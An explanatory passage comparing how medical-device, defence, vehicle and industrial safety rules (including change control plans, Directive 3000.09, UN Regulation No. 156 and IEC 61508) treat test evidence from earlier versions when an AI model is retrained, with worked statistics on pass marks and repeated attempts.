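Suppose the new model detects 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94%. The lower bound is just under 92%, so the model passes the first test. If the protocol had set aside only 40 scans with bleeding and the model had detected 38, it would have scored higher, at 95%, but failed because the lower bound would have been about 85%. The size of the test set therefore matters as much as the pass mark, and the maker has to commit to both before seeing the results.

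The old version's record helps the maker choose a sensible pass mark, and the old model serves as the comparison for false alarms, but none of its runs count as runs of the new model. If the maker wanted the software to detect strokes as well, that change would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

When another device later claims substantial equivalence to this one, the law also requires the comparison to use the version authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small retrainings from gradually lowering the standard for competitors.

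Repeated retraining still raises the chance that a model passes by luck. A model that detects exactly 90% of bleeds has about a 5% chance of passing the first test. If the maker tries ten such models, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A sound plan therefore needs the same protections as a sealed test, including a correction for repeated attempts.

### Updates to weapons, vehicles and other AI systems

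The US Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The directive requires any change made after a weapon has passed its initial operational testing to go through verification and testing again. Testers run regression tests, which repeat earlier checks on the new version, to confirm that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, so the old results serve as a baseline. The directive gives no formula for counting developmental runs towards the reliability of a retrained system. That judgement stays with the testers, who have long disagreed about how far to trust developmental data.

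Regression tests fit this limited purpose well. If a targeting system correctly refused to fire in 500 old scenarios, all 500 are worth repeating after retraining, and even one new failure would show that something got worse.

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates for road vehicles since 2021 in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates. Before each release, it must identify the affected software versions and determine whether the update alters anything that the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. The regulation doesn't specify how many of the miles driven on the old software count as evidence for the new version.

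The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted more general guidance on evaluating AI, the TEVV-Athlon framework (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As Pan and colleagues describe the initial public draft, evaluators state their objectives, build evaluations that fit the context, apply the measurements, and then question the resulting evidence. An evaluator would have to decide when stating objectives whether the claim concerns a particular version, and ask when questioning the evidence whether old results still apply to that claim. The steps are meant for designing an evaluation and don't include a rule for giving credit to earlier versions.

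### The same retrained model under different rules

The rules give the old version's record quite different jobs:

| Rule | Use of the earlier record | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Full credit for the identical version in similar use | The record starts again |
| DO-178C | No failure rate from development levels | Developers meet the development objectives |
| 510(k) | The old device is the yardstick | The maker shows substantial equivalence |
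| French railway law | The old system's safety is the yardstick | Overall safety must be at least equivalent |
| Change control plan | The old version helps set the pass mark | The new version takes the agreed tests |
| Directive 3000.09 | Old results are a baseline | Testers check that safety features still work |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The existing approval defines what matters | The maker checks whether the approval is affected |

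None of the standards or regulators lets a developer add an old version's failure-free runs to a new version's total. They all require someone to know exactly which version ran, so firmware records and version numbers matter a lot. They differ on whether an operating record should be turned into a number. IEC 61508 uses the record to assign a level, while civil aviation relies on the development process.

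IEC 61508, DO-178C and the two equivalence rules date from before developers routinely retrained products in service. Applying them to a learned system often depends on deciding what counts as a part. Retraining changes a single module, the model, but that module makes nearly all the decisions. An engineer might reverify only the model and leave the surrounding software alone, but that would still mean reverifying almost everything that could fail.

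The change control plan covers retraining, but its test is only as strict as the pass mark. Its plan allowed the scan reader that missed 24 of 400 bleeds to be released to hospitals, whereas a single miss would have ruled out even SIL 1 under the IEC's annex.
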